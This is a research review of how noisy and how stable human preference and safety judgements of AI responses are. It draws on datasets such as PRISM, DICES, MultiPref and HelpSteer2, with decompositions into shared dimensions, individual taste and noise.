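*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly measures how consistently people judge AI responses. Participants brought recent queries from their own ChatGPT accounts and compared two answers to each, only one of which drew on personal details they had supplied. They rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

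| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Repeat agreement | Ceiling, equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

A third of the preferences had changed after three days, even though the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. But the sample is tiny, and treating its 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 77% for repeat agreement. The corresponding equal-noise ceilings run from 68% to 87%. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people made the comparisons.

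The design could also bias the estimate in either direction. All 75 first judgements favoured one response, so the repeats left out pairs that people had originally called "about the same" and would probably have judged inconsistently. But someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as inconsistent without having reversed their preference. About 18% of judgements in the main dataset were ties. If the second round had as many, and a forced choice would have split them evenly, repeat agreement would rise to about 77%. Participants were also reading about their own lives, which may have made their first answers easier to remember.

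Ties account for a lot of disagreement between people too. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and contradicted each other 10% of the time. In about four fifths of their disagreements, then, one judge called a tie. Forcing the judges to choose would make some of those ties look like conflicts of taste.

The gap between strong and slight preferences is what we would expect if noise were concentrated on close pairs, though with so few comparisons it could be chance. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) indirectly supports the first explanation. It found that annotators who disagreed with each other were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses at least twice while reading. If this is a sign of indecision, some of that disagreement comes from people who could easily have answered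 the other way.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the strong preferences for its model. A single set of weights shared across users predicted 72.8% of those choices for people the model hadn't seen, against an average of 58.8% for pretrained reward models. The equal-noise ceiling for strong preferences is estimated at 85%, so modelling individual taste and using better features could add about 12 points. But the estimate comes from 46 repeats, which are compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 72% to 92%, so the shared model might already be at the limit.

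### When the same person scores the same text differently

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, go further and ask whether an unstable answer expresses a preference at all. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something. Its sign is low agreement when the question is repeated.
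- A *constructed preference* is one the person assembles on the spot from whatever happens to stand out. Its sign is sensitivity to wording.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from the task itself, such as a high score for a response that obviously failed.
- A *genuine preference* is stable over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts behaviour, and fits the person's related attitudes.

The first sign can mislead because weak preferences are also unstable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person whose rewards for two responses differ by 1 repeats their choice only 61% of the time. With 20 repeated items, that person's measured agreement could easily fall to 50%, the level Ghafouri and colleagues associate with non-attitudes. But the preference is real when averaged over many comparisons, and a model could learn it.

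Consistency also doesn't show which criterion a person is applying. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will repeat their judgements reliably and still differ from someone who takes it to mean "supportive". In the decomposition above, this difference counts as stable taste. That may not matter for personalizing an assistant, but it matters for finding out whether people's values differ.

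For evidence on repeated answers, they looked in PRISM for annotators who had scored responses to two nearly identical prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. About 20% of the pairs, 136 in all, were inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same response, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other 71, the annotators had scored different responses, and there is no reason those scores should match, so the 20% figure doesn't imply a repeat-agreement rate of 80%.

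Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 exact matches by hand. The scores differed by 35 points on average.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
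| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the link between content and category as support for their scheme, but they partly built that link into the scheme. Their typical non-attitude concerns generic or factual content on which they could imagine no plausible preference, so a greeting was likely to be put in that category. Because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the cases can't show how common inconsistency is. More than half of the cases concern content on which few people would want a personalized answer.

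Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. In PRISM's later turns, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and two such answers can be identical. One of the published examples is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions tips on investing, scored 100 and 50. The same message seems unlikely to have drawn the same tailored reply in two separate conversations. If the two copies appeared together, the 50-point difference reflects how the participant used the slider to compare identical texts, not a change in taste. Even true repeats in PRISM might have been shown beside different answers, and a plain answer looks better next to a bad one.

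Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were. They found three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words.

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
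| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

They interpret the large differences as constructed preferences, but the decomposition suggests that the differences don't all have the same source. For the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points, so part of the inconsistency is a wording effect that many annotators shared, which belongs to the item effect. For the app prompts, the average barely changed, but more than a fifth of annotators changed their score by over 30 points, with increases and decreases cancelling out. That could be occasion noise, or it could be a stable individual reaction to a phrase such as "penetration testing". Repeating each wording would distinguish the two. The executives prompts were so plainly harmless that nearly everybody scored them close to zero, which left little room for a shared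 shift or for individual changes.

### The inconsistency ratio

Few datasets contain exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues devised a measure that doesn't need them. Their inconsistency ratio applies to annotators who rated at least five prompts on one harm theme. It divides the variance of an annotator's ratings on that theme by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything the annotator rated. They read a ratio well below 1 as a sign of structured preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Annotators' average ratio was below 1.

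A perfectly consistent person can do badly on this measure, because it doesn't measure repeat agreement. Someone might score five prompts about weapons at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 because they range from a history question to a bomb recipe, and give exactly the same scores a month later. If their ratings on other themes are equally spread out, their ratio is about 1. PluriHarms deliberately covers the full range from harmless to harmful, so this could plausibly happen.

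The ratio varies by domain. In a statistical model of 2,216 ratios from 97 annotators, the variance was 0.036 between harm themes and 0.008 between annotators, with a residual of 0.026. Theme therefore accounts for about half of the variation and annotator for about a ninth. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report the ratio for each theme, so we can't say whether violence, for example, produces steadier ratings than privacy. Even with those figures, a theme could have a high ratio only because its prompts are more varied.

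Demographics, politics and personality measures predicted almost none of the differences between annotators. But annotators with high ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65), and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are also more permissive. The correlation could also arise because some annotators make finer distinctions. A strict annotator who scores everything about self-injury near 100 will have a low variance within that theme, while one who distinguishes a safety question from a request for instructions will have a higher variance and a lower average, and may be paying closer attention. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using consistency scores to filter or weight annotators, but note that nobody yet knows whether this would improve reward models. If the scores came from the ratio and not from repeated answers, filtering could remove the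 annotators who make the finest distinctions.

### How much disagreement is stable

Researchers who know the flip rate can correct a split vote for noise. If a fraction f of people pick the first response and each answer flips with probability ε, the fraction whose settled preference is for the first response is

π = (f − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 0.113, a 70:30 vote implies that 76% of people really prefer the first response. If everyone preferred it, we would see an 89:11 vote. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies the same general idea to classifiers. It separates annotators' stable opinions from noise in the labels, then scores a classifier against the stable opinions.

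This correction estimates how many people are in the minority but not who they are. If a person is equally likely to hold either preference, one answer identifies their settled preference with 89% confidence. A matching second answer raises this to 98%, and a conflicting one returns it to 50%. A second answer therefore shows which first answers are more reliable, but it doesn't make the best guess more accurate on average.

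We need A_same and A_diff for the same people and items to calculate the stable share of disagreement. Combining rates from different studies can give impossible results. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators agreed with each other on 70% of helpfulness comparisons. Combining that with the 68% repeat agreement above gives a stable share of minus 7%, but a variance can't be negative. The *RMB* annotators had a list of key features to consider for each prompt, while the returning ChatGPT users relied only on their own taste, so there is no reason the two rates should be compatible.

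A rough calculation for Community Alignment has the same weakness but gives a sense of scale. If the population's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, as the earlier calculation assumed, two random annotators would agree on about 59% of comparisons. If annotators also repeated 68% of their own choices, a little over a fifth of the disagreement between them would be stable. Across the 95% interval for repeat agreement, the stable share ranges from zero to nearly half.

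Under the same assumptions, the formatting preference reported by Movva and colleagues, with its spread of 0.42 in log-odds, would account for about 4% of all disagreement, or roughly a sixth of the stable part at the central estimate. Other shared dimensions would account for more of the stable part, and the rest would be individual taste. A proper measurement of repeat agreement could change these fractions a great deal.

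*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) comes closest to the right design, but its annotators rated how similar two responses were, not which they preferred. Several people rated the same pairs on a five-point scale, then rated some of them again after a long delay with the order reversed. Agreement between people was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Yet every repeated rating was within one point of the original.

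This suggests that people have their own stable standards for what counts as similar, at least for meaning. But the one-point tolerance is generous. Two random ratings on a five-point scale would meet it 52% of the time, and a person whose rating moved one point on every repeat would pass despite being quite noisy. A large stable component in preference data would also produce low agreement between people and high agreement between each person's repeated judgements, but judging similarity may be easier to do consistently than choosing a favourite.

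None of the preference studies described here measured both repeat agreement and agreement between people on the same comparisons. The returning ChatGPT users each judged their own queries, so we can't compare their stable choices with other people's to see whether they followed a shared dimension. The ratings in *Hidden Consensus* come from three people per prompt, but each person judged it only once, so we can't measure repeat agreement.

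Collecting the missing data wouldn't be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is too few to judge an individual, because agreement measured on 20 items has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Averaging over a few hundred annotators would still give a precise estimate.

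If the repeated items came from Community Alignment's fixed prompts, researchers could fit the shared dimensions to everyone's first answers, leaving out the repeated comparisons. They could then measure how much of each person's stable deviation on those comparisons the fitted dimensions predict. Any stable deviation left unpredicted would reflect either individual taste or a shared dimension that the model missed. More annotators would help separate the two.

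## Safety and style: data in which many people judge the same items

In PRISM and most of Community Alignment, a model can connect two users only through the embeddings of the texts they read. When everyone judges the same items, users can be compared directly, without embeddings. If two people repeatedly differ from the average on the same items and in the same direction, they have something in common, whether or not a language model represents it.

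### The DICES ratings

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains two collections of safety ratings in which many people judged the same conversations. The conversations come from a corpus in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each has at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
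| Raters | 123, all in the US | 173, in the US and India |
| Raters left after quality checks | 104 | 160 |
| Coverage | every rater judged every conversation | 60 to 70 ratings per conversation |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |

Raters answer yes, no or unsure to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. A single "yes" makes the rater's overall verdict unsafe. In DICES-350, just over 60% of overall verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

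The one-yes rule magnifies small differences between raters. If the 16 answers were independent, someone who says yes to 2% of questions would call 28% of conversations unsafe, and someone who says yes to 4% would call 48% unsafe. The rule also hides the reason for each label, since a rater who objects to bias and one who objects to medical misinformation both produce the same "unsafe" label.

Each of the 104 raters in DICES-350 judged all 350 conversations. A component of the resulting matrix would stand out from noise if it explained about 0.5% of the variance, according to the formula used earlier for PReF's role-played choices, where the threshold was 2%. Nobody seems to have published the matrix's singular values. Most analyses of DICES compare demographic groups, as *GRASP* (2023) does, or model raters one at a time.

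### How much of the disagreement is strictness

The simplest difference between raters is strictness, or how readily they call things unsafe. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted a model to 101,286 DICES ratings by 252 people. In the model, each verdict depends on an underlying sense of harm, the sum of an effect for the conversation, an effect for the rater and a remainder. The rater calls the conversation unsafe if the sum passes a threshold.

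Their table gives the exponentiated standard deviations of these effects. The values below are their logarithms, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 1 by definition.

| Source | Standard deviation | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement about a given conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.89 | 32% | none |
| Rater's strictness | 0.85 | 28% | 42% |
| Remainder | 1.00 | 40% | 58% |

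The first two sources together explain 60% of the variance, close to the 58.8% that Homan and colleagues report for the same model, so the conversion is probably right.

Strictness is therefore a large single dimension, but it doesn't account for more than half of the disagreement about a given conversation. The rest includes everything raters object to selectively, as well as occasion noise. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore more complex relationships between raters and conversations. Thirteen raters worked on both of the first two rounds of collection, which covered the same 990 conversations. If any of them judged a conversation twice, those repeats could give a first estimate of occasion noise.

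Raters could also differ in how strongly they react to more serious harm. Experts had graded some of the conversations from benign to extreme, and Homan and colleagues estimated a separate slope on that scale for each rater. The average slope was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between raters, so nearly everyone reacted in the same direction. These differences in slope add only about a hundredth as much variance as differences in strictness. But severity is a single scale chosen by experts, so the slopes don't measure whether one rater minds slurs and another minds bad medical advice.

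Differences in strictness also make the missing spectrum harder to calculate than it looks. Suppose four raters agree completely on how four conversations rank from least to most unsafe, and differ only in how unsafe a conversation must be before they label it unsafe (1).

| Rater | Mildest | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
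| Most lenient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has rank 4 and an effective rank of 3.1. Subtracting each rater's and each conversation's mean would remove strictness from a continuous scale, but here it leaves three dimensions of similar size. A researcher who did this with DICES verdicts could report several dimensions of disagreement when there was only one. To avoid this, a researcher can first fit a threshold for each rater, as Homan and colleagues did, and then look for structure in what the thresholds don't explain. Graded ratings would reduce the problem. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) has such ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, from an average of 32 people per prompt-image pair.

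Careless or hostile raters can add a spurious dimension too. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) models safety labels by giving each rater one probability of calling a safe utterance safe and another of calling an unsafe one safe, which makes it possible to identify trolls who reliably give the wrong label. Repeated judgements wouldn't expose these trolls because their answers are consistent, and a few of them would create an axis on which they oppose everyone else.

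### Individual raters and demographic groups

The usual explanation for differences in safety ratings is demographic. In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters in DICES-350, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gap may be real, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce an equally significant gap on around five of the 350 conversations.

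Homan and colleagues estimated group effects across the whole dataset. Race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection together had a marginal R² of 0.28, or 0.30 when race could interact with the other variables. These figures overstate the role of demographics because they include the round of data collection, and the third round used different conversations with a higher share of unsafe content. Adding the group variables to a model that already included individual raters and conversations raised its R² only from 0.588 to 0.604. This small increase doesn't show that groups are unimportant, because a separate effect for each rater already absorbs their group's average.

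Most of the variation in strictness is between people in the same demographic group. A rough calculation from the published coefficients and group sizes attributes just under a third of it to differences between groups. Leaving out South Asian raters, who were much stricter than average, reduces that share to about a fifth. Many of these raters probably worked in India, and the model has no term for country, so their strictness may have as much to do with location or recruitment as with ethnicity.

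The table estimates the share of a rater's verdicts, safe or not safe, that a model would predict correctly. The estimates are for normally distributed effects and a model that has the exact value of each effect it uses.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict safe) | 68% |
| The conversation's average | 73% |
| The conversation's average and the group's strictness | 76% |
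| The conversation's average and the rater's own strictness | 81% |

So the rater's own strictness accounts for about 7 points and the group's for about 2. Twenty verdicts from a new rater would recover roughly 85% of the variance in strictness.

This is a much larger gain than any per-user reward model has reliably achieved on Community Alignment or PRISM, and it needs only one number per person. Strictness could also explain some or all of the gain in studies that model each annotator separately. Aroyo and colleagues cite one by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, who gave each annotator a separate output on top of a shared network and improved performance on tasks such as detecting hate speech. To test this explanation, a study would need to compare its full model with a baseline that has a shared score and one offset per annotator. If the full model does better, the annotators differ in what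 they object to.

### What raters object to

The most direct evidence on this comes from Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They fitted a small set of rules to each DICES-350 rater's verdicts. A language model first marked which concepts each conversation contained, such as "model: changing the subject". A rule is a combination of concepts, and the rater's model predicts "unsafe" if any rule applies. Oesterling and colleagues then compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' verdicts. They found three patterns among raters who called replies unsafe when the experts didn't:

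- Some reacted to harmful messages from the user even when the chatbot's reply was safe.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected to follow-up questions that invited more discussion of a harmful topic.

The first pattern is a misunderstanding of the task, but it could still produce a stable axis shared by many raters, which a singular value decomposition couldn't distinguish from a difference in values. The other two patterns look more like real differences of opinion about how a chatbot should behave.

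However, the analysis used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor-quality work. The accuracy of over 80% in the paper's abstract is for language models acting as annotators, not for people. Many different sets of rules can also fit 350 verdicts about equally well, so two raters with the same outlook could end up with different rules. Splitting one rater's verdicts in half and fitting rules to each half would show how much the rules vary by chance.

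Differences in strictness can also look like differences in content. Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority verdicts of each demographic group. If 55% of one group and 45% of another call a borderline conversation unsafe, the majority verdicts differ, and the first group needs an extra rule, which will describe whatever the borderline conversations happen to contain. For example, Millennials, unlike raters from Generation X and older, had a rule about friendly changes of subject after a false claim, which applied to a conversation about a flat Earth. Millennials may view misinformation differently, or they may just have a slightly lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe.

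If two groups differ only in strictness, the stricter group should call more conversations unsafe, including all or nearly all of those the lenient group calls unsafe. Experts and raters in DICES-350 come close to this pattern. The expert verdict was unsafe and the raters' majority verdict was safe on 30% of conversations, while the reverse was true on only 4%.

Strictness may have more than one dimension. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts scored chatbot answers on several qualities. Expert A gave a higher score than Expert C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%, but the gap depended on the quality. On how well the answers maintained boundaries, Expert C gave 332 of 360 answers (92%) a 2, while Expert A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Expert C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Expert A gave a 4, which is close to the overall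 rate of 92%, so the two sets of scores are nearly unrelated. If people have a different threshold for every question, a dataset with 16 questions could contain up to 16 dimensions of strictness.

### Why strictness vanishes from comparisons

Strictness affects ratings but not choices between two responses. Suppose one person scores three answers 5, 4 and 3, and another scores them 3, 2 and 1. The ratings form a matrix of rank 2. But each person's preferences depend on the difference between two of their own scores, and these differences are identical, so the matrix of differences has rank 1. In general, if user u's rating of response j includes a personal constant c_u, the constant cancels when we subtract one rating from another:

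(c_u + m_j + p_uj) − (c_u + m_k + p_uk) = (m_j − m_k) + (p_uj − p_uk)

On the DICES estimates, this would remove 42% of the disagreement about a given conversation. The same people with the same tastes would therefore appear to differ along more dimensions in a safety dataset of ratings than in a style dataset of comparisons. Researchers can't conclude from a higher rank in the safety dataset that people disagree in more ways about safety.

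Part of a rater's strictness will not cancel in comparisons. Some people call more replies unsafe because they care more about harm relative to helpfulness. They will also choose a refusal over a helpful but risky answer more often, so their caution appears in comparisons as a real dimension of preference. The rater effect in Homan and colleagues' model combines this caution with differences in how raters use the scale, and only comparisons in which one response is riskier than the other would separate the two.

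A fair test of whether safety has more dimensions than style would have the same people compare pairs of replies for safety and pairs for style. With existing data, the closest option is to fit each rater's thresholds, remove them and count the dimensions that remain. Both counts would also need a correction for noise, because yes-or-no verdicts and forced choices have different error rates.

### Sources of disagreement about style

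In style datasets, fewer people judge each item than in DICES. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two of these datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair scoring each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between an annotator's two scores as the preference, which mostly cancels out how strict the annotator is. Strictness can still matter at the ends of the scale, where a generous annotator who prefers one response may give both a 5, and the preference is recorded as a tie.

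Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely sources of disagreement.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
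| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The samples were small, and with 100 pairs, a share of 38% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Coders also agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6).

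Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than noise or annotator error. The coding doesn't establish this, because it identifies how the two responses differ, and most pairs differ in length or format. Coding a sample of pairs on which annotators agreed would show whether such differences are more common when people disagree.

Noise alone could also explain how often the annotators disagree. Ignoring ties, four people with identical preferences who repeated 80% of their choices when asked again would disagree on 38% of pairs, almost exactly the rate in MultiPref. The only measurement of repeat agreement on AI responses described earlier was lower, at 68%. Both explanations could be true, since an annotator who finds the advantages of a long and a short answer about equal may choose between them at random.

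Even if all the sources of disagreement reflect stable taste, they would affect rank differently. Verbosity and format are plausible shared dimensions, because someone who likes short answers to one question may like them for many others. Movva and colleagues' finding that annotators differ most on prose versus lists supports this for format, and verbosity was one of the seven attributes of PReF's simulated users. With an underspecified request, such as one for a chatbot that "pretends to be a PostgreSQL server", one person may want the chatbot to describe itself and another may want a command prompt, but we learn little from this about how they would read the next ambiguous request. Disagreement over errors may depend mostly on who noticed them.

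None of the disagreements in the HelpSteer2 sample came from safety refusals, so an analysis of that dataset would probably not reveal a caution dimension, even if its annotators differed widely on safety.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. These models identified contested pairs better than standard reward models did, by 0.16 in area under the ROC curve. Identifying such pairs is useful for deciding when an assistant should ask for clarification. But a distribution shows how much people disagree about a response, not who is on each side, so it is compatible with any number of dimensions.

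### Five designers and the limits of small panels

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tried to determine what kind of disagreement a preference dataset contains. They recruited two separate groups of five professional designers to compare graphic designs from four image generators. One group judged the designs on five criteria and the other on four, with 80 prompts per criterion. For each prompt, a designer's choices between pairs of images gave a ranking of all four.

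Two designers agreed on about 58% of pairs on average. Agreement ranged from 55% for color harmony to 61% for whether the requested text appeared correctly. People agreed about as often on films or sushi in other datasets that Zhu and colleagues analysed in the same way.

Some designers also applied much stricter standards than others, which the rankings can't show. When they flagged images for containing things the prompt didn't ask for, the share they called "major" ranged from 3% to 26% across designers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration.

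The paper reports that a single designer matches the panel's majority 74% of the time, and it uses this figure as a ceiling for its best model's 61% accuracy. But that majority includes the designer's own vote. Five people tossing coins would score 69% by the same method. Comparing each designer with the other four, and counting ties as half a match, gives about 60%, so the model may already be about as accurate as another designer.

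Zhu and colleagues tested for factions by counting cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts. The observed rates were between 6% and 15%, significantly below chance for four of the nine criteria. They conclude that the designers share one weak order of preference, with some noise, and that a model would find no factions among them.

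But low cycle rates don't rule out factions. If five designers form two blocs with opposite tastes, one bloc has at least three members and wins every vote. Its ranking has no cycles, so the majority's doesn't either. The same holds when designers are spread along a single dimension of taste. In the earlier notation, designer u's preference for j over k is (m_j − m_k) + a_u(b_j − b_k), which only rises or only falls as a_u increases. The designer with the middle value of a_u is therefore on the winning side of every vote, so the majority's ranking matches that designer's and has no cycles. We would therefore expect few cycles whether designers differ along one dimension of taste or none.

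One designer in each group disagreed with the others more than anyone else. In the first group, this designer was in the pair with the lowest agreement on all five criteria and never in the pair with the highest. If the designers were interchangeable, this would happen to at least one designer less than 1% of the time. In the second group, one designer was in the lowest pair on three of four criteria, which would happen to at least one designer by chance about 75% of the time. Zhu and colleagues don't report what share of all disagreement these two people account for.

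The outlier in the first group could have a distinctive taste that many other designers share, a taste of their own, or noisier judgement. A group of five is too small to show which. Once the average is subtracted, the five people's differences span at most four dimensions, and a single unusual person can create one of these alone. Suppose 18% of people share a taste, as Movva and colleagues estimate for preferring prose to lists. A random panel of five would include nobody with that taste 37% of the time and exactly one such person 41% of the time. Only 22% of panels would include the two or more people needed to see that the taste is shared. A random sample of 104 people, the number of raters in DICES-350, would include about 19 who share it.

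## Political and moral content: one main axis and a large remainder

One axis leaves much of political disagreement unexplained. Only some datasets show a single main axis, even though politics looks like the best candidate for a low-rank pattern, since a person's party helps predict their views on taxes, guns and abortion. In a survey of US citizens, a second axis explained nearly as much as the first. Among people who rate fact-checking notes on X, the first axis is about four times as strong as the second. Neither dataset involves AI responses, and we know much less about those.

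### Three shares of political opinion

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, carried out the decomposition that preference datasets don't yet allow. They reanalysed a survey by David Broockman, who asked 1,137 US citizens 13 policy questions in early January 2014 and asked 513 of them the same questions again in late February. The answer options for each question ran from left to right, with the status quo in the middle, the typical positions of the two parties on either side of it, and more extreme positions at the ends.

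The model gives person i's answer to question j in wave t a position on a continuous scale:

Y*_ijt = β_j θ_i + ν_ij + ε_ijt

θ_i is the person's place on one ideological axis, and β_j is how strongly question j depends on that axis. The term ν_ij is a departure that the person repeats in both waves, and ε_ijt is whatever changes between them. In this report's terms, these are a shared dimension of taste, stable individual taste and occasion noise. Cutpoints for each question convert the position into one of the options offered, and they also absorb the population's average view. The shares below are therefore shares of disagreement, averaged over the questions.

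| Source | Share of variation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology, one axis | 14% | 11–17% |
| Idiosyncrasy | 42% | 38–45% |
| Instability | 45% | 41–48% |

Adding a second axis raised the share attributed to ideology by 10 points, to 24%, and left the share for instability unchanged. The increase came from the share attributed to idiosyncrasy, so some of what had looked like individual taste was a second shared dimension. A third or fourth axis might account for more of it, though 13 questions can't support many axes.

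Leaving out the idiosyncratic term, by contrast, raised the single axis's share from 14% to 18%, because the axis absorbed some of the individual taste. Per-user reward models with no term for individual taste could overstate their shared dimensions in the same way.

The mix of ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability in people's opinions varied a lot between issues. Opinions on Medicare, taxes, social security and health care were the most ideological. Opinions on immigration were the most idiosyncratic, in that people gave steady answers that their other answers hardly predicted. Opinions on unions were the least stable.

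One axis also explained more of the variation among respondents who scored high on political knowledge (23%) than among the rest (12%), and the best axis differed between the two groups. Attitudes to guns and unions were the strongest predictors of other opinions for the less knowledgeable respondents, but among the weakest for the more knowledgeable. Broockman had also surveyed state legislators, and on the issues put to both legislators and citizens, one axis explained 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens.

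Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, analysed panel surveys from Britain, which is not a two-party country, and again found that idiosyncratic opinion is widespread and affects people's political choices.

The exact shares depend on the response scale. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the options into left, status quo and right, the ideological share rose to 20%, and the share due to instability fell by the same amount. People are more consistent about which way policy should move than about how far. A choice between two AI responses records only a direction, so the 20% figure may apply better to such choices. However, the survey's options were all arranged from left to right around the parties' positions, which should have made an ideological axis easy to find.

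### How an axis can be real and explain few answers

An axis that explains 14% of the variation has a correlation of √0.14, or 0.37, with a single answer. If an issue divides the population evenly and all the terms are normally distributed, knowing someone's exact position on the axis lets you correctly predict their side with probability ½ + arcsin(0.37)/π, or 62%.

| What is known about the person | Share of variation | Correct side of an evenly split issue |
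|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Position on one axis | 14% | 62% |
| Position on two axes | 24% | 66% |
| Every stable opinion | 55% | 77% |

The last row gives the accuracy ceiling. The same shares imply that people asked twice would take the same side 69% of the time, close to the 68% of the time that the ten returning ChatGPT users did.

A 12-point gain from one number per person is large compared with the gains from the per-user reward models described so far. When the shares are converted to log-odds, with instability treated as the noise, the ideological axis typically shifts a choice by about 1, enough to move it from 50% to 73%. This shift is more than twice the spread Movva and colleagues found for prose versus lists. An axis can therefore be well worth modelling even if it leaves most individual answers unexplained.

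### The case that measurement error hides structure

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argue that voters look incoherent mainly because single survey questions measure their views poorly. They averaged many questions on the same broad area, such as the government's role in the economy or moral issues. The averages were well structured and stable over time, and became more so with more questions. Their stability could approach that of party identification, and they predicted presidential votes much better than single questions did.

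The three shares above already imply a result of this kind. Let I, S and N be the shares for ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability, and suppose every question depends equally on the axis. The correlation between a person's average over k questions in the two waves is then

(I + S/k) / (I + (S + N)/k)

| Questions averaged | Correlation between waves | Share of the average explained by the axis |
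|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 45% |
| 13 | 0.83 | 68% |
| 30 | 0.91 | 83% |

Averaging answers to 30 questions makes the public look stable and ideological, though each single answer is exactly as unpredictable as before. Averaging cancels individual taste along with noise, because neither consistently pushes answers in the same direction across questions. The result shows that a shared axis exists and that wavering answers to single questions are no evidence against one, but not that everything cancelled was error. Checking that requires asking the same people the same question again, and in the two-wave survey nearly half of what averaging would cancel was stable.

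Stable averages within broad areas also don't determine the number of dimensions. A person could hold a steady position on the economy and an unrelated steady position on moral issues, which would make two.

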